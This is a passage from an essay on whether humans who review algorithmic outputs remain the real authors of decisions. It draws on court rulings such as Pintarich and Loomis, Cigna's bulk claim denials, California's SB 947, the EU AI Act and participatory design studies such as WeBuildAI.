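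All three judges in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) thought the letter naturally meant that the payment would clear the debt. But two of them held that the tax office had never decided to cancel the interest. They said a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest because he wrongly believed he had no authority to cancel so much.

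*Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (AUSPUBLAW, 2018) explains that the majority in *Pintarich* took this test from an earlier judgment by Justice Finn. In that case, a member of a refugee tribunal had signed his ruling on the day that the applicant's adviser sent in further arguments. Nobody doubted that he had thought about the case, and the dispute was about when his conclusion became final. The majority turned Justice Finn's description of how decisions are usually made into a reason for finding that no decision had been made.

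Justice Kerr dissented. He thought that the expectation of a human mental process "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He asked whether the officer had acted within the office's normal practices and whether the world at large would see the result as a decision. If Celantano had dictated a letter, received a mistyped version and signed it unchecked, the office could not have disowned it. Kerr also doubted the majority's assurance that such cases would be rare.

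The majority's test is closer to moral authorship because it requires somebody to have made up their mind. But in this case it protected the organisation that had failed to think, at the expense of the man who relied on its letter. Under this test, an agency that sends out letters without any of its staff reading them first would be bound by fewer of its letters than a careful agency would. The majority admitted that people might find the outcome unfair.

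Kerr's test is better for deciding whom a letter binds, which was also Hobbes's question about authors. It doesn't require pretending that Celantano had judged Pintarich's request. Contract and estoppel are other ways Australian law can bind people to what they appear to have promised. Estoppel can stop someone from going back on a statement that another person has relied on. The judges raised both arguments at the hearing but refused to let Pintarich add them so late, because the tax office might have brought different evidence.

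### Considering a score without relying on it

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors also said he was the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. Loomis objected that he could not challenge a score whose workings were a trade secret, and that a score based on group data denied him an individual sentence.

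In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld Loomis's sentence but limited how judges may use risk scores. A judge may use a score to help divert a low-risk offender from prison, assess whether supervision in the community would be safe, and set the conditions of that supervision. The score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor on supervision. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Every report containing a score must carry written warnings, for example that the method is secret and that the score identifies high-risk groups rather than individuals.

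These limits are hard to apply. If a low score can keep one offender out of prison, a high score makes prison more likely for another. The legal scholar Christopher Slobogin says in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* that, other things being equal, a high score makes a person much less likely to avoid prison. The Harvard Law Review's *State v. Loomis* (2017) describes risk assessment as a potential solution to judges' anxiety about sentencing, and a judge who wants that relief has a reason to rely on the score despite any warning that comes with it.

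Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately because she thought her colleagues had used "consider" and "rely" interchangeably. In her view, a judge may constitutionally consider a score, which means weighing it with everything else, but may not rely on it, which means depending on it. The distinction is sensible, but only the judge knows which happened. The main evidence in Loomis's case was the sentencing judge's own statement, at a later hearing, that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. The justices accepted this, finding that he had given the score little or no weight, although he had named it among his reasons for refusing probation. But he was defending his own sentence, and he was no better placed than the recruiter to say what he would have decided without the machine.

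Justice Abrahamson would also have required judges to explain on the record the tool's strengths and weaknesses and its relevance to the particular offender. She complained that her court did not understand COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and received few answers, yet they had refused to let COMPAS's maker, Northpointe, file a brief.

### A signature in 1.2 seconds

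In 2023 the non-profit news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months of the previous year, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The insurer's software flagged claims where the diagnosis was not among those accepted for the treatment, and a doctor could then sign the refusals in bulk without opening any patient's file.

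Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the process used simple sorting technology to speed up payment for common, inexpensive tests, and that nobody went without care, because the review came after the treatment. That answers part of the criticism, but a patient may still have to pay the bill. Patients sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed, without deciding whether the refusals were lawful.

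The doctors were present, qualified and free to refuse. Unlike Celantano, they also acted intentionally. But a doctor who intends to reject a batch of fifty claims may not have reached a conclusion about any of the patients. A law that requires only a doctor's signature would count the batch rejection as fifty medical decisions.

California's Senate Bill 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, bars employers from relying *solely* on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies *primarily* on one, a person must corroborate the decision rather than just sign it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) lists it as Chapter 859 of that year's statutes. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the state's labour federation sponsored the bill and its Chamber of Commerce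 opposed it, citing compliance costs and potential penalties.

National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* describes what human review involves under a California law that takes effect on 1 July 2027. The reviewer must check the system's output against the information behind it or other material, such as personnel records or interviews with witnesses. If she can't corroborate the output, or finds it misleading, the employer may not use it. The employer must tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on a system, that a person corroborated the output, and whom to contact. The worker can also ask for a description of her own data.

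A Cigna-style click would fail this test, but someone who carefully checked the wrong thing could pass it. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing Dana, who packs 70 boxes an hour when the target is 90. Her manager corroborates the output by checking the records and confirming the figure. Dana is slow because she spends part of each shift teaching new staff, but the duty to corroborate doesn't require the manager to ask whether boxes per hour is a fair reason to dismiss her. If the manager does find out about the teaching, she could treat the output as misleading and refuse to use it.

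This law wouldn't help the carer, because it doesn't cover hiring. An earlier bill with the same nickname would have covered it, but Newsom vetoed that bill in 2025. He objected that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools", according to HR Dive.

### What a reviewer must be able to do

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that make high-risk systems, including software for filtering job applications, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the temptation to trust it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,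 training, authority and support.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect in July 2026 and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those used in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products.

Article 14 would help the recruiter considerably. The vendor would have to explain the ranking's limits to her, and her manager could hardly claim that she had authority while punishing her for overriding it. But the article mainly governs what she must be able to do. If she has all these abilities but approves the top ten names without opening a file, the system's design may still comply.

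Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act also relaxed the restriction on automated decisions. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they inform people and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter rules remain for sensitive data, such as health data.

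The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had already explained meaningful involvement in its guidance on AI and data protection, written under the earlier law. Under that guidance, reviewers must play an active part, not a token one. They need the authority and competence to go against the recommendation, and they should weigh it, look at all the available data and consider other factors. The Cigna doctors had the authority and competence but would fail on almost every other point, while the recruiter would pass for any file she really read.

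### What each test requires

A person is present in all these cases, but their presence alone is not a reliable defence in any of them. Beyond that, the tests have different requirements.

| Test | Power to change the result | Consideration of the case | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA judgment | Not enough if the score settles nearly every case | Not examined directly; what counts is how strongly the client draws on the score | None from the reviewer; the person affected can ask about the logic of an automated decision |
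| *Pintarich*, majority | Assumed | Required: someone must have reached a conclusion | Not required |
| *Pintarich*, Justice Kerr | Required: the officer must have authority | Not required if the result looks like a decision | Not required |
| *Loomis* | Required: the score may not decide | Required | Required: factors that independently support the sentence |
| California's SB 947 | Required: the employer must drop an output that fails the check | Required, as a check on the output | A notice that someone corroborated it, but not why |
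| AI Act, Article 14 | Required | Must be possible | Not required |
| British test, with guidance | Required | Required | Not required for the involvement to be meaningful |

Several of these tests depend on words such as "solely", "primarily" and "strongly" to describe the machine's influence. None of the judges or legislators explained how to measure that influence, although the before-and-after test given to Irene and Paul would be one way. The Wisconsin case offers a cruder measure, because the state's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10 per cent of cases. An officer who had agreed 300 times in a row would have needed to explain why, but the justices set no expected rate of disagreement for judges.

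Consideration is the most important requirement for authorship, but also the easiest to fake. Reasons are easier to check, which makes *Loomis* the strictest test as written. Its weakness is that the justices believed the judge so readily. A rule that combined the British idea of involvement with Abrahamson's demand for recorded reasons would come closer than any of these tests alone to the second half of moral authorship, the readiness to give and defend reasons.

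### Do the tests reach the values in the system?

All these tests focus on the moment when a person receives the machine's output. Most of the carer's trouble began earlier, when the vendor chose to predict appraisal ratings and nobody at the firm asked whether it should.

The Wisconsin justices came closest to examining such a choice. They observed that COMPAS predicts reoffending and identifies treatment needs, whereas a sentence is also meant to deter, punish and keep dangerous people apart from others. They therefore called using the tool to set a sentence's length "a poor fit". This objection is to the target variable, so it would hold even if every prediction were accurate. A court could raise the same objection to a hiring system that predicts high ratings from past managers when the employer wants people who are good at the job.

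The justices examined the use of gender less closely. COMPAS takes account of whether an offender is a man or a woman, and Loomis argued that this was unfair even if men do reoffend more often. The parties could not agree on how the tool used gender, because the method was secret. The justices still approved of its use because, they said, it made the predictions more accurate. Accuracy can't settle whether a man should be judged on other men's records, and Northpointe had decided that he should before any judge considered the question. Loomis's argument belonged in a claim under the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, but he had not brought one.

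Legislators can settle some questions of value themselves. The German law at issue in the SCHUFA case allows businesses to use a credit score only if the data behind it are demonstrably relevant, and never if the score rests on addresses alone. Parliament had decided that nobody should lose a loan merely because of where they live, though the referring court seriously doubted that the law was compatible with the GDPR. California's new law forbids employers to use a system to infer a worker's protected status, or to predict that she will exercise her legal rights and penalise her for it.

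Such prohibitions cover only the values that a legislature has thought of, and career gaps are not usually among them. Discrimination law may still apply, because women do more unpaid caring than men and a penalty for career gaps is therefore likely to affect them more. In Britain and the EU, an employer may then have to show that the penalty is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, so someone at the firm would have to defend the standard itself. But they could wait until a complaint arrived to start thinking about it. A man who had nursed his father might also be unable to bring the same claim.

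Suppose instead that the carer relies on Article 22 and obtains human intervention. The recruiter reads her file carefully, applies the firm's definition of a "high performer" and turns her down again. Under almost any of these tests, the rejection is now a human decision, even though nobody has asked whether those four years should count against her.

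## Which working arrangements keep people as authors?

A court can make the firm send the carer's file back to the recruiter, but it can't make her think about it. Whether she does depends on how the firm arranges her work. The firm can change what she sees and does with each file, or it can change who writes the rule that the system applies. Most experiments measure whether people reach the right answer more often in individual cases. But people can be right without being authors, so better accuracy doesn't show that authorship has increased.

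### Changes to the individual case

| Arrangement | How it should help | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer records a judgement before seeing the machine's | She has to form her own view, and the record shows what it was | A full reading of every file, which uses up much of the time saved |
| The machine shows considerations but no verdict | She has to do the weighing | Slower decisions, and somebody still picks the considerations |
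| The reviewer gives reasons for agreeing as well as for overriding | Agreement stops being the easy option | Minutes per case, and a temptation to use stock phrases |
| The reviewer has time and protection when she disagrees | She can act on a view she already holds | Staff hours, and some bad overrides |

Researchers have tested early judgement more thoroughly than the other arrangements. They usually have people judge first to measure reliance, as in the before-and-after test given to Irene and Paul, but a firm could make this its normal practice. Psychologists call this a *cognitive forcing function*, because it interrupts quick acceptance and pushes people to think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to aviation and medicine, where a doctor may have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the obvious one.

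In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing functions reduced people's reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which summarises this research, describes a 373-person experiment about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three different forcing functions failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. They failed especially with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who are presumably the most inclined to rubber-stamp the AI's advice.

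Even so, the early record can help establish authorship when someone's first decision matches the machine's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers can't infer anything about her reliance on the machine in that case. But if the recruiter wrote "advance" and her reasons before the software produced the same answer, the firm can still tell that she got there without its help on that file. It also helps to record how sure she was, as *More Isn't Always Better* did on a seven-point scale. A recruiter who rejected the carer with a confidence of 2 and then changed her mind has less to explain than one who started at 7.

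### A second reader instead of advice

Even if the recruiter judges first, she must still decide when to defer to the machine, which people do badly. Berger and colleagues propose a procedure that removes that decision. In their *hybrid confirmation tree*, a person and a machine judge each case separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. Otherwise, their shared judgment is the decision.

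Let p_H be the chance that a person is right and p_AI the chance that the machine is. If everyone's mistakes are independent, the procedure gives the right answer with probability

p_H p_AI + p_H (1 − p_AI) p_H + (1 − p_H) p_AI p_H.

The first term is the probability that the first person and the machine are both right. The other two are the probabilities that one of them is wrong and the second person agrees with the one who is right, with one term for the first person being right and one for the machine. If both people and the machine are each right 80 per cent of the time, the sum is 0.64 + 0.128 + 0.128, or about 90 per cent.

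Berger and colleagues simulated the procedure by forming every possible pair of people from ten earlier experiments and using the decisions they had made without AI. The procedure was right about 4.5 percentage points more often than people who had received the machine's advice. The gain was larger for weaker decision-makers (8 points) than for strong ones (1.9 points). But when the machine was wrong, the procedure did about 12 points worse than advice did. People who have already answered tend to stick to their answer, which protects them from bad advice, while a fresh second reader often repeats the machine's mistake. The procedure did better overall because the machine was right 77 per cent of the time.

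Berger and colleagues say that a person approves every final choice, but the procedure protects authorship better than approval alone would. Two of the three judgements must match and only one is the machine's, so at least one person has reached each decision independently. No arrangement in which the machine advises first can guarantee this. The guarantee holds only if the second reader doesn't know the machine's judgement, and it covers only the verdict. Both readers could still be applying the vendor's idea of a "high performer".

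The procedure also takes a lot of time. To reach the carer, the firm would need someone to read all 400 files, which takes about 67 hours at ten minutes each. If the first reader and the machine disagreed on 32 per cent of them, as they would in the 80 per cent example, the 128 second readings would take another 21 hours. The firm would then spend more time than if it had never bought the software. A more realistic plan is to use the procedure on 40 files drawn at random from the whole pool, including those below the cut-off. That takes about nine hours, including second readings, and gives the firm some chance of noticing what happens to carers.

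### Considerations without a verdict

The software could instead list the parts of the carer's file that are relevant to the job, without recommending "advance" or "reject". It would do less than a Socratic assistant, which questions the user, but would probably be quicker.

This differs from adding an explanation to a verdict, which has a poor record. *AI Watchdog* reports that, across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the machine's answer took less effort than working out the answer unaided. Facts often meet that condition. For example, a recruiter can quickly check a claim that an applicant lacks a driving licence. Value judgements seldom do, because a recruiter checking whether four years spent as a carer should count against an applicant has to work out the answer anyway.

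There is less evidence about withholding the verdict. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) showed people the intermediate steps of a complex task and found that this could help in particular circumstances, such as hard tasks where the machine's advice was misleading. It worked better when people explicitly considered each step. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study in which people were less likely to accept wrong answers when shown part of the machine's solution than when shown no explanation, and less likely still when shown the complete solution. Revealing less therefore doesn't always make people think more, since a full solution gives them something to check. It is hard to say whether this carries over to a question such as the carer's, which has no solution to check.

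Whoever writes the list also has a lot of influence. If it includes "four years out of work" but omits "managed her mother's medication, finances and care staff", the case is nearly decided. The firm could let applicants see their lists and add to them, which would take little effort.

### Reasons for agreement, and protection for disagreement

Many firms ask staff to justify overrides but not agreements, which makes agreeing easier. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* lists asking people for their reasons, whether they accept or reject the machine's suggestion, among the forcing functions researchers have used. It also says that stricter functions improved decisions but made systems less pleasant to use. This gives some support for asking for reasons in both cases, but it doesn't isolate the effect of asking when people agree.

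The time required is easier to estimate. If a written reason takes three minutes, a recruiter who overrides the system on six of 100 files spends 18 minutes on reasons if only overrides need them, and five hours if every decision does. In the second case, she will end up pasting in stock phrases or having a chatbot write the reasons. It would be better to require reasons for overrides and for one in five agreements, chosen at random after she has decided. That adds about an hour, and because she can't predict which agreements will be chosen, she has reason to think about every file.

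There is even less direct evidence for protecting reviewers who disagree, but the case for it is simple. In the Nevada benefits office, a referee triggers an inquiry by rejecting the software's draft but not by signing it. To remove this penalty for disagreeing, an organisation has to investigate the same share of overrides as of agreements. Investigating the same number of each isn't enough. If a recruiter overrides the software six times and agrees with it 94 times, investigating six of each makes an inquiry certain for an override but only about 6 per cent likely for an agreement.

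The protection also has to cover reviewers whose objections turn out to be wrong. Otherwise they will object only when they are certain, and nobody is certain about the unusual files.

### How WeBuildAI turned judgements into a rule

None of these arrangements lets the recruiter change what counts as a "high performer". For that, the firm would have to let people help make the rule. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known attempt to involve people in this way, a year's work with 412 Food Rescue. This Pittsburgh non-profit sends volunteers to carry surplus food from shops to shelters and food pantries. Its dispatchers often chose recipients for convenience, and 20 per cent of the recipient organisations got 70 per cent of the donations. Sending more food to poorer neighbourhoods would be fairer, but volunteers would have to drive further.

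The researchers recruited 23 people from the staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations. They settled on factors such as travel time, poverty rate and weeks since the last donation. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation, and the researchers used the answers to estimate how much weight that person gave each factor. The value of a donation was a weighted sum, β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, where each x is a factor and each β is the person's weight for it. Participants could also write a scoring rule by hand, and those who completed the study chose whichever model represented them better. One volunteer noticed that she had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones. When she wrote her rule, she decided that size shouldn't matter.

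For each new donation, every person's model ranked the possible recipients, and the *Borda rule* combined the rankings. If there are m options, a voter's first choice gets m − 1 points, the second gets m − 2, and so on down to 0. The points determine the final ranking, and a dispatcher chooses from the top options. Participants also discussed how much each group's vote should count, and on average gave the organisation's staff 46 per cent of the voting power and the donors 11 per cent. Tested on past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equitably than the dispatchers had, without a loss of efficiency.

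Only 15 participants finished, nearly all of them white, and none of the people who ate the food took part. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally don't know how the food reaches them, and that staff who work with them spoke on their behalf.

### What the models leave out

The weighted sum is the weakest part of this method. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a donated kidney. Each participant compared three pairs of patients, who differed in factors such as expected years of life gained, time on the waiting list, number of dependants and past crimes.

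In a weighted sum, if one dependant is worth 5 points, two are worth 10. One participant rejected this, because the suffering is enormous whether one child or two might lose a parent. This person considered only whether a patient had any dependants. Others counted dependants only if they were young. Some ignored time on the waiting list until it approached five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Half the participants used thresholds or similar adjustments.

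A more flexible formula could handle much of that, but not the four participants who changed their minds as they talked or the six who were unsure of their answers. One participant had said that a patient's working hours after the transplant shouldn't matter, but began to see them as a sign of quality of life when faced with an actual pair of patients. A model fitted to such answers treats the change as noise, although it may be when the participant decided what to value.

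Keswani and colleagues did not test how well any model would have predicted these people's choices, and three comparisons would have been too few to do so. The food-rescue models trained on people's answers matched between 56 and 94 per cent of their answers to new questions, depending on the participant. But a model can match a person's answers without matching her reasons, and she would have to defend those reasons.

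### Does voting on a rule make people its authors?

*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) argues that when many people contribute components to an AI system, they have a legitimate claim on how others use it. The researchers acknowledge that they assembled and ran their own systems centrally, without any collective governance. People can also have a claim to a say without ever exercising it, and someone who supplied a component may never have thought about what the whole system is for.

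Voting comes closer to keeping people as authors, but it can produce a result nobody would have chosen. Suppose three people each have a model that ranks four applicants, and the Borda rule combines the rankings.

| Applicant | Points from Nadia | Points from Omar | Points from Petra | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

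B wins easily, although nobody ranked B first. This is milder than Victor's dismissal, where two of the three panel members opposed the result. Nadia can honestly tell A that she preferred A, thought B nearly as good, and accepts the Borda rule that combined the rankings. She is an author of the outcome if she thought about the values in her own model, understood the rule and could have objected to it. She merely supplied data if she clicked through fifty comparisons and never heard of the rule.

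Even careful voters are authors only of what they voted on. In the food-rescue project, the researchers, not the voters, chose the factors. They sensibly kept those that people mentioned most often and that had reliable data, and left out the type of organisation because it might prompt biased answers. *What if I Don’t Like any of the Choices?* uses the assignment of pupils to schools to argue that collecting individual preferences may hold back progress towards justice, and calls for more expressive forms of participation. For example, if the hiring firm let staff vote on how much weight to give a career gap, nobody could use that vote to say that appraisal ratings are a bad guide to merit.

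The same problem affects thresholds. Suppose the manager thinks that missing a strong applicant is 1.5 times as bad as advancing a weak one, and a representative of the applicants thinks it is nine times as bad. The cost formula gives a threshold of 0.4 for the manager and 0.1 for the representative. If the firm averages the thresholds, it gets 0.25, which implies a ratio of 3. If it averages the ratios, it gets 5.25, which implies a threshold of 0.16. Somebody has to choose which to average, and in many offices that would be the person who built the spreadsheet. It would be better for the manager and the representative to talk first, since either might change their mind. Keswani and colleagues likewise suggest citizens' assemblies, in which selected people deliberate before they settle a policy.

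It also matters who gets invited. Since 2016, officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a tool that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment when someone calls the county's hotline. The county reported that it had held meetings with "key external stakeholders". According to *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), the official evaluation lists these stakeholders as the county's own staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Other researchers had recorded the views of affected families, but no official document mentions those views, even as something the county considered and rejected. The food-rescue researchers also relied on staff to speak for clients, but they said so and gave their reasons.

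Real participation takes a lot of time from the people involved. Each participant who finished the food-rescue project attended four or five sessions and was paid $10 an hour. *The Right to AI* (2025) cites the project as evidence that participation can bring a system's output closer to local values, but warns that people tire of repeated consultations that change nothing. If a firm asks carers how much a career gap should count and then keeps the vendor's default, it will have a harder time getting them to answer again.

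### When overrides add errors

Any arrangement that encourages people to disagree with a machine will lead them to override some correct answers. Suppose a machine answers yes or no in 1,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong. If reviewers override 40 wrong answers and 60 right ones, they correct 40 errors and introduce 60, so the total rises from 100 to 120.

These reviewers aren't careless. They overrode 40 per cent of the wrong answers and less than 7 per cent of the right ones, whereas 100 overrides chosen at random would have included only about ten wrong answers and left 180 errors. They still add errors overall, because the machine's right answers outnumber its wrong ones by nine to one, and overrides reduce errors only if more than half of them fall on wrong answers. An organisation that knows it has reviewers like these, and cares only about accuracy, should stop them from overriding.

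But nobody can do this sum until somebody has said what the right answer is in every case. In hiring, the machine is "right" if it correctly predicts who would get top appraisal ratings. Suppose that in 30 of the 60 bad overrides, the reviewers advanced carers whom the firm's managers would have marked down. If the firm now decides that years of caring must not count against them, and this changes the right answer only in those 30 cases, the machine was wrong 130 times, not 100. The reviewers corrected 70 of its errors and created 30, so the number fell from 130 to 90. The same decisions by the reviewers now count as reducing errors overall, when before they counted as adding to them.

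The arithmetic is sound under either standard, but it gives no reason to prefer one over the other. The gains that Berger and colleagues calculated don't either, because they depend on knowing the right answers to questions such as whether a video was fake.

Reviewers could abuse this point by calling every mistake a difference of values. To prevent that, the firm can ask anyone who overrides the machine to say whether it was wrong about the case or the standard itself is wrong. The firm can check claims about the case against the facts. Objections to the standard should go to whoever has the authority to change it, and that person should have to reply.

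### Oversight as an excuse

Ben Green (not the Green who defined moral deskilling) made the most serious criticism of all these arrangements in a 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies expect, so the policies do harm by making faulty or controversial systems look legitimate. An agency can answer any objection by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and can blame her when something goes wrong.

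The drone experiment gives some support to this worry. Faas and colleagues found that participants decided more accurately only when the system left them a single option, which was also when they felt least responsible. The researchers ask whether to require human oversight when the safest design leaves the overseer nothing meaningful to do.

Green wanted institutions to take over much of the work that these policies give to individuals. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and could refuse permission.

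If the hiring firm had faced such a review, someone would have had to defend appraisal ratings as a measure of merit before any applicant was ranked. That judgement was missing from the carer's case, and the recruiter could not have supplied it, however careful they were. A private firm has no electorate, but it could put the question to staff representatives and a few former applicants. Green's proposal is untested, however, and a review panel can rubber-stamp too. If the panel consists of people like Allegheny County's "external stakeholders", its approval will shield the system from criticism even better than the recruiter's involvement did. The review also complements the other arrangements more than it replaces them, because a panel that meets once a year won't read individual files such as the carer's.

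### Doing without the system

A review means little unless the reviewer can say no. Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum, in *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*, give a general reason for refusing more often. They contrast judgement, which involves imagination, empathy and deciding which values are relevant, with "reckoning", the calculation that computers do. Values can enter reckoning only as fixed inputs. They fear that people will confuse reckoning and judgement, and they call for "inaction" on replacing judgement with reckoning.

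This makes the inputs sound more fixed than they need to be. The food-rescue volunteer changed her inputs when she saw what they implied. But Moser and colleagues are right about cases that nobody foresaw when choosing the inputs, such as the carer's.

Without the ranking, the hiring firm would have to spend more time reading or accept fewer strong applicants, and it can roughly estimate either loss. The recruiter could read all 400 files in 67 hours. If she has only a day, she could draw fifty at random, which would give every applicant, including the carer, a one-in-eight chance of being read. Suppose that 100 of the 400 applicants are strong. A random fifty would contain about twelve of them, whereas the ranked fifty would contain at least thirty if even the last has a 60 per cent chance of being strong. That is a heavy loss for a firm with forty vacancies, but twelve strong applicants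 may be plenty for a firm with one, and the recruiter could tell the carer exactly why her file went unread if it wasn't drawn.
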